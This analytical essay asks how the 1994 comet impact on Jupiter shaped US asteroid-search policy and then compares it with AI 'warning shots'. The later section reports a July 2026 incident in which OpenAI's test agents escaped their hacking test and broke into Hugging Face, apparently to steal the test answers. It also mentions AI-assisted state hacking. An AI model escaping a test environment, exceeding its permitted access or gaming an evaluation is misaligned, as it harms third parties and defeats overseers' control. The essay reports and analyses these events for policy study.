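In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon examined why officials take up some problems and ignore others. He described three largely independent processes: people come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections and public mood change what politicians want. Policy changes when someone connects all three during a policy window, a short period in which a prepared proposal can succeed. A disaster can open a window without warning, but some windows open on schedule, for example when a law is due for renewal. Kingdon thought a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. Usually it strengthens a concern people already have, or adds to a series of similar events.

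In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined what he called focusing events. These are sudden and rare, they do harm or point to greater harm in future, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depended partly on who was ready to use the event. Earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and had policies to recommend. Hurricanes had no comparable advocates, and Congress paid less attention to preventing hurricane damage.

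In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that individuals often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, most participants thought that K was more common as the first letter of English words than as the third. The reverse is true, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they added that seeing an overturned car temporarily makes a driver think accidents are more likely.

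The theories imply different responses to the comet. If availability was the main influence, concern should have risen wherever people saw the pictures, then faded. If Kingdon and Birkland are right, the response should have been strongest where a proposal, a sponsor and a group of advocates already existed.

The collision only partly fits Birkland's definition. It harmed nobody, and astronomers had announced it fourteen months ahead, so it was not sudden. Suddenness matters in his account because it leaves officials and opponents little time to keep a subject off the agenda. With so much notice, NASA had as long to prepare a refusal as astronomers had to prepare a request.

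### Attention and the standing of experts

The comet's best-documented effect was to draw attention to the danger of impacts, though much of the testimony came years later. Heidi Hammel of the Hubble team told NASA 25 years afterwards that the comet was "a sort of punch in the gut" and had made the need to monitor Earth's neighbourhood clearer. The Planetary Society's *What the Shoemaker-Levy 9 Impact Taught Us*, a page credited to her, compares the impacts to a shot across the bow. *The Planetary Report* (1995), the society's magazine, similarly said that the collision had "cranked up the volume" of an existing and often bitter debate about the danger.

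Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, tried to explain the public's reaction within months of the event. Benford (1994), in *The Big Wham*, argued that people judge a risk less by statistics than by whether it is dreadful and unfamiliar, and that an impact is both. He also did the calculation that he expected to leave readers cold. An impact that killed 5 billion people once in 50 million years would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. At $75,000 a life, roughly what rich countries paid to save someone through cancer screening, preventing those deaths would be worth

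100 × $75,000 = $7.5 million a year

which he thought was about enough to find all the nearby asteroids within a decade. He predicted that the drama of such a calamity would make governments take it seriously, and he thought more legislation was on the way. The next search requirement that became law came eleven years later. Benford may have been right about what people felt, but the feeling did not produce money or laws at anything like the speed he expected.

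The one specific account of the comet raising an expert's standing concerns Lindley Johnson, who later became NASA's first Planetary Defense Officer. In the year before the impacts, he was leading an Air Force study team that had been trying to convince its superiors that the Air Force should track asteroids as part of its surveillance of space. According to NASA, Johnson's work became a major part of the Air Force's study of future space capabilities once astronomers found that the comet was going to hit Jupiter. If that order of events is right, the forecast was enough to make his superiors listen before the impacts happened.

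The accurate forecast was good evidence that astronomers could calculate orbits and give useful warning, but few politicians had doubted this. They doubted whether something so rare deserved public money, and the forecast had almost no bearing on that question. The comet was also weak evidence about how often Earth is hit. It could make officials more willing to listen to Shoemaker or Morrison, but it gave them little reason to accept a larger estimate of the risk.

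### Did the ridicule stop?

Advocates often say that the impacts ended the "giggle factor". Time's *Look Out*, published in early 1993 before anyone had discovered the comet, suggests that it was already declining in Congress. The article quoted a congressional aide as saying there had been "a high giggle factor" when members first heard about the danger, and reported that this was no longer so. The aide was probably too optimistic, since George Brown still felt he had to apologise for the subject when he opened his hearing that March. But the committee he chaired had taken it seriously enough to request two studies and hold the hearing without being prompted by the comet.

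The same article describes the sobering effect of an earlier warning. In 1992 astronomers said that Comet Swift–Tuttle, about 10 km across, might hit Earth in 2126, but they later withdrew the warning. Weapons scientists and their critics had been arguing all summer over whether the report of the Los Alamos workshop should mention nuclear explosives at all. Gregory Canavan, who oversaw the report, told Time that the alarm "brought everyone's thinking into focus", and the two sides compromised in time to distribute the report in November. Canavan favoured a nuclear option, so he had an interest in saying that events had settled the matter. Still, by his account, Swift–Tuttle had begun to quiet the dispute two years before the collision with Jupiter.

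Ridicule continued after the July 1994 impacts. Eight days after the last one, the Los Angeles Times quoted the columnist William Pfaff mocking the idea of a congressionally funded search. He asked why anyone should prevent "the eventually inevitable", since the world will end at some point. Benford reports that Pfaff preferred to spend the money on Bosnia. Spiked's *Near Earth, but far out* (2003) called a state-funded asteroid information centre "the most bizarre branch of the British state".

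After 1994, a politician who raised the subject could point to photographs, which made it safer to ask for a small search. That was probably the change that mattered, rather than an end to the jokes. Two days after the last impact, the Los Angeles Times reported that the scientists were gaining "new respectability", but it gave no example of a sceptic who had changed his mind. No member of Congress is on record as having mocked the idea in 1993 and supported it in 1995 because of the comet.

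### A plan waiting for its moment

The argument from Kingdon's theory has better support. Morrison and his colleagues had published a search plan with cost estimates in 1992. Brown already wanted a search, and his committee was drafting a NASA bill in July 1994. When the fragments struck, the committee only had to add a short clause. The clause's ten-year deadline also had a partial precedent, because the 1992 plan's supporters had said that their telescopes would find most of the large asteroids within ten years and nearly all of them within 25.

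The search also had broad support among the people who had studied the problem, including those who wanted weapons. According to Morrison (2003), astronomers, American weapons scientists and Russian defence experts at an international meeting in Erice, Sicily, in April 1993 agreed that governments should develop a search like Spaceguard. This was a month before Brian Marsden announced that the comet might hit Jupiter.

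Teller insisted on practising with nuclear explosives on real asteroids, partly to learn how to deflect them and partly because he thought it would take years to get other countries to consent. Shoemaker, the astronomers and Pete Worden, the Air Force colonel who had organised the meeting, opposed him. Because Teller refused to sign a statement against such tests and the majority refused to sign one in favour, they compromised by writing that "many of us" thought the building and testing of defences could wait until a specific threat appeared. According to Morrison, nearly everybody except Teller held this view.

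The collision could have helped either proposal, since the plumes supported the case for interceptors as well as for telescopes. In September 1994, two months after the impacts, Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood told about 150 Russian scientists at a formerly secret nuclear city that testing bombs on asteroids was urgent. In May 1995 Teller called for one to three experiments a year, beginning with tungsten blades to slice up asteroids about 100 m across and moving on to nuclear explosives if the blades failed. The House clause and NASA's 1998 commitment covered only the search. The comet helped the search proposal, which was cheap, already written down and acceptable to nearly all the experts, but it did not determine the choice between the two policies.

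### Brown, better detectors and the weapons laboratories

Brown's sponsorship is the simplest rival explanation for the House vote. Before the comet was discovered, he told Time that there was "a significant possibility of an impact" and that something could be done about it. He ruled out any "hare-brained scheme" costing billions, but wanted to plan ahead and prepare a launch vehicle. At the March 1993 hearing he argued that a search would "remove the guesswork", according to Morrison's copy of the statement. Brown already held these views, so the comet at most helped him persuade others. He lost the chairmanship after the Republicans won the House in November 1994, so the July bill was the last NASA bill he could shape as chairman.

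Better detectors allowed NASA to promise so much in 1998 for so little money. Morrison told Time in 1993 that the proposed survey would have been "completely impossible" with the photography of ten or fifteen years earlier. The switch to electronic detectors had started well before the comet. According to Landis and colleagues, Spacewatch pioneered electronic scanning in the 1980s, originally for a statistical study of comets and asteroids in general, and NASA funded an electronic detector for the Lowell Observatory's telescope in 1992.

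A count of new large asteroids in Morrison's newsletter shows how much depended on one modern system, the Lincoln Laboratory's LINEAR:

| Period | Found by LINEAR | Found by all other searches |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 1998 | 11 | 9 |
| July–December 1998 | 29 | 10 |
| January–June 1999 | 22 | 12 |
| July–December 1999 | 29 | 7 |
| January–June 2000 | 41 | 12 |

LINEAR found 132 of the 182, or 73%, while the other searches together found a steady ten or so every half-year. LINEAR used detectors that the Air Force had developed to track satellites, so the comet cannot explain why the technology existed, but it might help explain why the Air Force and NASA used it to search for asteroids. Scientists were lobbying the Air Force Space Command in the week of the impacts, and the two agencies started a joint search in Hawaii in 1995. Together with Johnson's experience, this suggests that the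 comet is more likely to have had a lasting effect on the Air Force than on Congress. But the lobbying was already under way, and nobody involved has explained the decision to share the telescope.

Critics attributed the change to weapons scientists' need for work after the Cold War. Time reported that some participants in the Los Alamos workshop leaked this accusation to the press at the time. Morrison's recollections help explain their suspicion. Wood had claimed that any asteroid more than 4 m across would reach the ground and explode, that this happened about once a year, and that it killed an average of hundreds of people a year. This was false, since no such deaths were occurring. Some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that a 4 m asteroid is about the size of a nuclear missile. Teller suggested building a bomb a million times more powerful than any in existence to destroy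 the largest objects.

Mellor (2007) makes a subtler criticism in *Colliding Worlds*, arguing that research on the asteroid threat helped to legitimise war in space. She argues that the astronomers' story of technology saving the world from disaster drew them towards military solutions. Some of Morrison's own evidence supports her. The astronomers kept meeting the weapons scientists, and Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller in which Teller insisted on early experiments. But Mellor's argument is mainly about how asteroid research affected the idea of weapons in space, and it does not show that the weapons laboratories caused NASA to adopt a search.

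The outcome suggests that they did not. Teller had dropped his support for shooting down small asteroids by the spring of 1992 and had come to support a search with ground-based telescopes by January 1993, so the astronomers had more influence on him than he had on them. The laboratories also had little success with their own priorities. By the 1998 hearing, the government had cancelled Clementine II, a joint military and NASA mission that several witnesses and members wanted to revive. The military's main contribution was equipment, mostly from its satellite-tracking programme.

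### The films and the false alarm of 1998

NASA made its commitment ten weeks after the alarm over asteroid 1997 XF11 and less than two weeks after *Deep Impact* opened, but almost four years after the comet struck Jupiter. NASA's summary of the hearing, *Asteroids*, does not mention the alarm, either film or the collision. A summary leaves out most of what people say, so this is weak evidence, but it counts equally against attributing the commitment to any one of these events.

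The summary also records other motives. Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican chairman, was interested in mining asteroids for metals and saw the subject as a matter of economics and national security. He also suggested that NASA might be spending too much on Mission to Planet Earth, its $1.4 billion Earth-observing satellite programme, and that some of the money might be better spent on the asteroid search. A conservative who disliked that programme had a reason to favour the asteroid search even without the comet. In Kingdon's terms, the 1994 election had changed the politics.

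The comet may also have influenced policy in 1998 through films, since Scientific American writes that Hollywood "responded" to the collision with *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. But Hollywood could have thought of the subject without the comet. Benford describes a run of novels about impacts in the late 1970s, including one he wrote with Bill Rotsler, and the 1979 film *Meteor*. Space.com's account that Congress acted after both films cannot apply to the commitment of May 1998, because *Armageddon* had not yet opened.

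### Timing and money

The effects that followed quickly are the easiest to credit to the comet. The House committee voted while the fragments were still falling, and the next month NASA appointed Shoemaker's group, citing congressional direction as the reason. The bill then lapsed, NASA effectively rejected the group's plan, and Congress held no comparable hearing until 1998. This loss of momentum fits Tversky and Kahneman's observation that seeing an overturned car raises people's estimate of the risk of accidents only temporarily. The same observation casts doubt on NASA's claim that the pictures were still fresh in members' minds four years later.

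The clearest link between the week of the impacts and the 1998 commitment is the report of Shoemaker's group, which existed because of the House clause. At the 1998 hearing, Rohrabacher, Clark Chapman and NASA's own witness all based their arguments on it. Because a written plan lasts longer than an impression, the impacts could influence the commitment through the report even if no one at the hearing was thinking about Jupiter.

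Funding changed much less. NASA took until 1998 to spend the $3 million a year that the Spaceguard members had proposed for fiscal 1993, and Conway and colleagues attribute the large increases after 2009 to plans for astronaut missions. If the comet had convinced NASA's leaders that the danger was urgent, 1995 was the obvious time to raise the budget, but they turned down most of a $24 million plan that year.

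### Australia and Britain

People in other countries saw the same pictures in the same week, so their governments are a useful comparison. Australia had been searching for asteroids since 1990 with a 1.2 m telescope at Siding Spring. Landis and colleagues date the end of that search to 1996, two years after the collision, reportedly because the government stopped paying for it. Whatever the reason, the comet did not produce enough support to keep the search going.

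Britain acted later. By July 1999 Lembit Öpik, a member of Parliament, had become what Times Higher Education's *Threats from deep space require deep thinking* (1999) called "a vocal parliamentary lobby" on the danger. The article also mentions the films and the scientists' campaigning. In 2000 the government appointed a task force under Harry Atkinson, whose report is on the reading list of NOIRLab's *Workshop on Scientific Requirements for Mitigation of Hazardous Comets and Asteroids*. After the task force came the information centre that Spiked ridiculed. The task force was appointed six years after the collision but only about two years after the films and the 1998 alarm.

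This pattern fits what Kingdon and Birkland would predict better than it fits a simple effect of vivid pictures. In the United States, Brown had sponsored the issue since 1990 and a plan was ready. Britain moved once it had an active sponsor in Parliament. Australia had astronomers and a telescope, but they lost their support. Three countries are too few to prove much, and the United States also had far more money, a large space agency and the Air Force's telescopes. The comparison does show that the comet was not sufficient to start a search or even to preserve one, but not whether it was necessary in the United States.

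### If the comet had missed

Astronomers would almost certainly have searched for asteroids even without the comet. They had been doing so since 1973, and before anyone knew the comet would hit Jupiter, NASA was already paying for modern equipment, the House had held a hearing, and scientists from both sides of the weapons dispute had endorsed a larger survey. Within a few years, the new detectors would have made a fairly complete search possible on existing telescopes.

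The House clause is a closer question. The vote's coincidence with the impacts is less telling than it looks, because the committee was due to draft the NASA bill that summer anyway and had begun before the first fragment struck. What matters is whether the bill would have contained a search requirement without the comet. Let q be the probability that the committee would adopt the clause after the collision, and p the probability that it would have done so if the comet had missed. If the comet could only help, the probability that the clause depended on it is

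(q − p)/q

Suppose q was 0.9. If the clause had a 60% chance with Brown's support alone, the probability that the clause depended on the comet is about 33%. If it had only a 20% chance, that probability is about 78%.

Brown's enthusiasm and the existing plan suggest that the committee would probably have asked for a search even without the comet. But the committee already had both studies when it drafted a NASA bill in 1993, and Morrison's collection of its key language on asteroids includes passages from the original request and from 1994 but none from 1993. If the committee really asked for no search in 1993, the comet is the most obvious thing that had changed by the next summer. The collision seems more likely than not to be the reason the bill included the clause, or at least its ten-year deadline.

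The case that the comet influenced NASA's commitment is weaker. Without the clause there would probably have been no Shoemaker group, and Rohrabacher would have had no official recommendation to cite against NASA. But the Air Force's detectors, the false alarm and a Republican chairman with reasons of his own would still have been factors in 1998. Without the comet, NASA might have made a similar promise at the same hearing or up to several years later. The comet could not have had much effect on the budget, since NASA's spending rose so little after the collision.

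Several records could help establish how much of the change was due to the comet. The text of the 1993 NASA bill would show whether Brown had already tried to require a search, and drafts of the 1994 bill would show whether the clause existed before 16 July. NASA's files should contain the date of its decision to double the search budget. The date of the strategic plan that contained the 90% goal also matters. If NASA completed the plan before March 1998, neither the false alarm nor *Deep Impact* can have produced the goal. Air Force correspondence about the telescope in Hawaii could show whether Johnson's new audience affected what the service did.

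## What the case can teach about AI warning shots

Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and kill everyone. Many people who share that fear expect governments to do little until an AI system causes a frightening accident, which they call a warning shot. The comet's collision with Jupiter is a possible comparison, because scientists already knew of a danger to warn about and had a plan to offer when it happened.

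### What writers on AI mean by the term

In its loosest sense, a warning shot is an event that does limited or no harm but shows that a much larger harm is possible. *What is a "warning shot"?* credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with introducing the term to the field in 2019. Its example is an AI system that tries to take over a data centre but does little damage.

Other definitions of a warning shot are stricter. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, limits the term to global catastrophes that make people more concerned about future ones. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* includes any event that makes many governments and researchers much more worried. Shoemaker–Levy 9 doesn't meet the EA Forum's definition because it hurt nobody, and it meets the other only if it worried enough governments and researchers.

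If a warning shot is defined by the reaction it provokes, then warning shots work by definition. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objected that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone who doubts the danger can call the same event a minor bug.

### Arguments about how people would respond

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) asked whether any event would convince everyone that AI with general, human-like abilities was close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish.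 A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He thought no advance in AI would work like a fire alarm, because people can always explain an advance away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought.

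The comet worked a little like a fire alarm, since it made the asteroid threat safer for politicians to raise, but NASA still declined to pay for the proposed search. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they practiced doing so in school drills. In 1994, no agency had rehearsed a response to an asteroid warning.

Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn’t change the picture much*, based his argument on the COVID-19 pandemic. In early 2021 he advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He thought governments should find it easy to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, because few scientists wanted to do it and little money depended on it. They had not banned it by 2022, even after millions of deaths. Companies have far more to gain from AI than from this research,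 so he expected a warning shot to achieve even less with AI.

One reader replied with a list of threats that governments had handled sensibly, including "the asteroid tracking system". Another answered that Soares considers AI a harder problem than any of them. Both have a point. NASA's searches reached their goal, but slowly and mostly on a few million dollars a year, so they are a weak precedent for restraining a major industry. Soares may also have generalised too much from American experience, since a reader in Britain had found pandemic policy easy to influence there.

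Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any warning would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI, for example, companies might say the world needed better AI to defend itself. But they think an accident could help people who had prepared for one. Their precedent is the invasion of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted before the attacks of September 2001 gave them an excuse.

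*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely, early enough, vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and well-placed advocates must have a suitable policy ready. The essay applies most of these conditions to several possible events. An engineered pandemic would be vivid, but investigators might never establish that AI helped cause it, and doctors would want AI to help fight it. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but people already expect such attacks.

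The House committee voted for a search even though the comet's collision was neither sudden nor a surprise. Surprise may matter less than the list implies, at least when the remedy is small.

Other writers expect a stronger response. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes that catching an AI clearly trying to defeat its security and escape would be enough, though the writer does not claim this is likely. *Warning shots* (2026), an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that no catastrophe is needed. The writer reasons that politicians could delay acting on most disasters because their own lives were not at risk, but AI could kill them too, so once they understand this they should take it as seriously as a possible war.

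The asteroid case partly tests this argument. A large enough impact would also kill politicians, and members of Congress heard this in 1993 and 1998 without treating the search like a war. But they also heard that such an impact was very unlikely in their lifetimes. Personal danger apparently does not move politicians much unless they think it is likely, and people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

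### The comet and the July 2026 incident

The comparison below between AI and this comet appears to have no published precedent. The closest comparisons come from Soares's reader and Campanella (2024). In *Which AI risks matter*, Campanella likens the emergence of an intelligence that could marginalise humanity to a future asteroid strike.

The best AI event to compare with the comet took place in July 2026. OpenAI, a leading developer, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. The agents escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), they were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test. Інше ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says about 700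 agents took part. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

| | Comet, July 1994 | AI incident, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it showed | Comets still hit planets; nobody disputed this | AI agents can break into real companies; people disputed the cause and the remedy |
| Advance prediction | The planet and the dates, more than a year ahead | General warnings for years, with no date |
| Harm | None | A break-in at one company, with no reported deaths |
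| Cheapest serious remedy | A search costing about $5 million a year | Outside testing and compulsory incident reports |
| Most ambitious remedy | Weapons to deflect asteroids | Slowing or stopping AI development |
| Opposition | NASA officials with other priorities; ridicule | Much of the White House and parts of a rich industry |
| Proposals and sponsors | One costed plan and a committee chairman | Several competing bills with sponsors in both parties |

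Experts drew very different conclusions from the July incident. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests AI systems for safety, told Kahn and Forlini that nobody knows how to make powerful agents fully safe. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected a simpler failure of controls at OpenAI's laboratory. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted fewer restrictions on AI models because American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack. A critic at Lawfare accepted that the breach was real but thought OpenAI had used it to advertise the power of its products. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* found the public similarly divided over the company's announcement.

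Asteroid experts had also disagreed, mostly about weapons, but nearly all supported a search. For AI, the closest equivalent to that search may be independent testing. It appears in bills from both parties, in Anthropic's proposal and in the companies' agreement with the White House, although these differ on whether it should be compulsory and who should act on the results.

AI researchers had predicted this kind of incident, but could not say when it would happen or which company it would involve. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier incidents that drew little response from policymakers. In November 2025 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in several operations. An attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT then broke into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions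 of records. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July incident may have attracted more attention because OpenAI itself stressed its importance. The comet case fits this explanation, since NASA publicised the comet with daily press conferences.

The comet struck only once, whereas AI incidents keep happening. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge thought that what happened in July might not prompt regulation on its own, but would add to a series that was already alarming American officials. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect people to get used to each new kind of misbehaviour until it stops being news. The incidents of 2025 and early 2026 were ignored, as they would predict, but the reaction that July supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The comet case cannot show which view is right, because nothing similar followed for fifteen years.

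### What governments and companies did in 2026

Some responses clearly followed from the incident. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee summoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. But many of the year's measures had begun earlier or had other causes.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Connection with the July incident |
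|---|---|---|
| Early June | President Trump orders a voluntary system for testing new models | Came before it |
| 4 June | Two House members have a draft bill on AI | Came before it; led to the FRONTIER Act |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Presented as a response |
| 3 August | Letters to OpenAI from Congress and the states | Direct response |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Partly a response |
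| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord | Followed it, but continued an earlier policy |
| 1 October | AI Agent Accountability Act | Followed this and other incidents |

The AI Kill Switch Act seems to be the clearest result of the incident. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported it as a reaction to the hack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The July break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not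 have applied to it. The sponsors may have already had most of the text, or they may have written it too quickly to account for the details.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It deals with audits and incident reports, and it grew out of the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), seven weeks before the disclosure. The incident could have affected the timing but not the decision to write a bill. Suppose the sponsors had an 80% chance of introducing the bill that summer anyway, and a 95% chance after the incident. By the same calculation as for the House clause of 1994, the probability that its introduction depended on the incident is

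(0.95 − 0.80)/0.95 ≈ 16%

The White House had also begun to change course before July. Kahn and Forlini date the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that it alarmed security officials. In June Trump invited companies to let the government test models before release, and the government briefly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Like the June testing, the 29 September accord on independent checks of the most powerful models was voluntary. Trump refused to slow development, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

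OpenAI's pauses had more than one cause. In August the company told Axios that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). But it had first stopped some work after judging how dangerous the hacking abilities of Astra, an upcoming model, might be. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* notes that OpenAI already had a policy of halting development if a model's abilities became critical. The incident may have made the company apply that policy more strictly.

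The heads of AI companies went further in public than they had before. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a controlled industry-wide slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. *Warning shots* cites the "Pacing the Frontier" letter as another deliberate attempt to draw attention to the risks. Anthropic also drafted a bill under which a federal court could block a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The company said it had been promoting the bill's ideas since June, so the incident gave it a better audience for an existing proposal.

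Інше ТВ oversimplifies when it credits the incidents with a worldwide rush of AI laws in the autumn. Many of the laws it lists protect children from chatbots or stop people from copying someone's face or voice. It also acknowledges that China was already preparing a general AI law and that Europe had postponed part of its own. American states had started early too. Connecticut's legislature had passed a broad AI law by 7 May, and the governor signed it even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked him that day to veto it.

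Members of Congress from both parties used the incidents to argue for more regulation. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported that by 21 September two House members had introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would set standards for detecting and shutting down dangerous agents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for new rules at a hearing on 30 September, although Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that this put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. The next day he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced a bill that could make companies liable, even criminally, when their agents hack something, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell said in September that Congress had "lost three years" on independent testing, as Schlosser (2026) reports in *Sen.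 Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’*.

In November she and a Republican colleague wrote to the White House that AI-enabled cyberattacks were outpacing the country's defences. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the letter followed a week of computer failures at airlines and a bank, which the head of homeland security blamed on ageing equipment. In 1994, by contrast, it was clear that the comet had caused the marks on Jupiter.

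Voters gave the subject more weight in the midterm elections of 3 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres, so many voters may have been thinking about electricity and water rather than rogue agents.

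Yet Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, as Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends. The asteroid clause almost certainly lapsed the same way in 1994. But Lieu has fared better in this year's election than George Brown did in 1994. His party has just won both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and he will join its House leadership in January. He can reintroduce his bill from a stronger position, though Trump can still veto it.

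### Objections to the comparison

Asteroids do not adapt or change course to avoid detection, whereas developers replace AI models every few months, and a capable model might behave well only while someone is testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers cannot trace an AI's misbehaviour to a faulty part, as NASA could after the Apollo 1 fire. These are good reasons to doubt that a register of AI systems would protect people as well as a catalogue of asteroids. They matter less for predicting how politicians react to an alarming event, since Congress can respond to a problem without a complete solution.

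The difference in speed matters more. After the comet struck, NASA took almost four years to commit itself to a search. With Shoemaker's figures and about 1,860 large asteroids still undiscovered, the chance that one would hit Earth in that time was only

4.2 × 10^-9 × 1,860 × 4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^-5

or about 1 in 32,000. The delay was therefore almost harmless. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI, but the technology changes greatly in four years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called even three years "a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a proposed limit on state laws.

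Cataloguing asteroids also costs far less than restraining AI development would. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That is roughly $60 billion a year, or 20,000 times NASA's search budget in 1998. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. It does not measure the cost of slowing development, but it shows how much money opponents can say is at stake. Testing and incident reports would cost much less, so the comet is a better guide to whether governments will adopt those measures than to whether they will halt AI development. It offers little encouragement to people who believe only a halt would be enough.

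Weapons scientists and astronomers stood to gain from spending on the asteroid threat, but no company earned money by leaving it alone. AI companies, by contrast, profit from the same systems they warn about. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Some AI companies do support regulation, but they have reason to prefer rules they can easily meet.

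Searching for asteroids was cheap and no industry opposed it, yet it still waited years for modest funding. That should lower expectations of what a single AI incident would achieve, though the comet did no harm and concerned a much rarer danger. Oil spills and nuclear accidents, which Thomas Birkland also studied, are closer comparisons because the oil and nuclear industries had profits to defend. Some AI security experts have already made the nuclear comparison, telling Kahn and Forlini that governments would not act without a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979.
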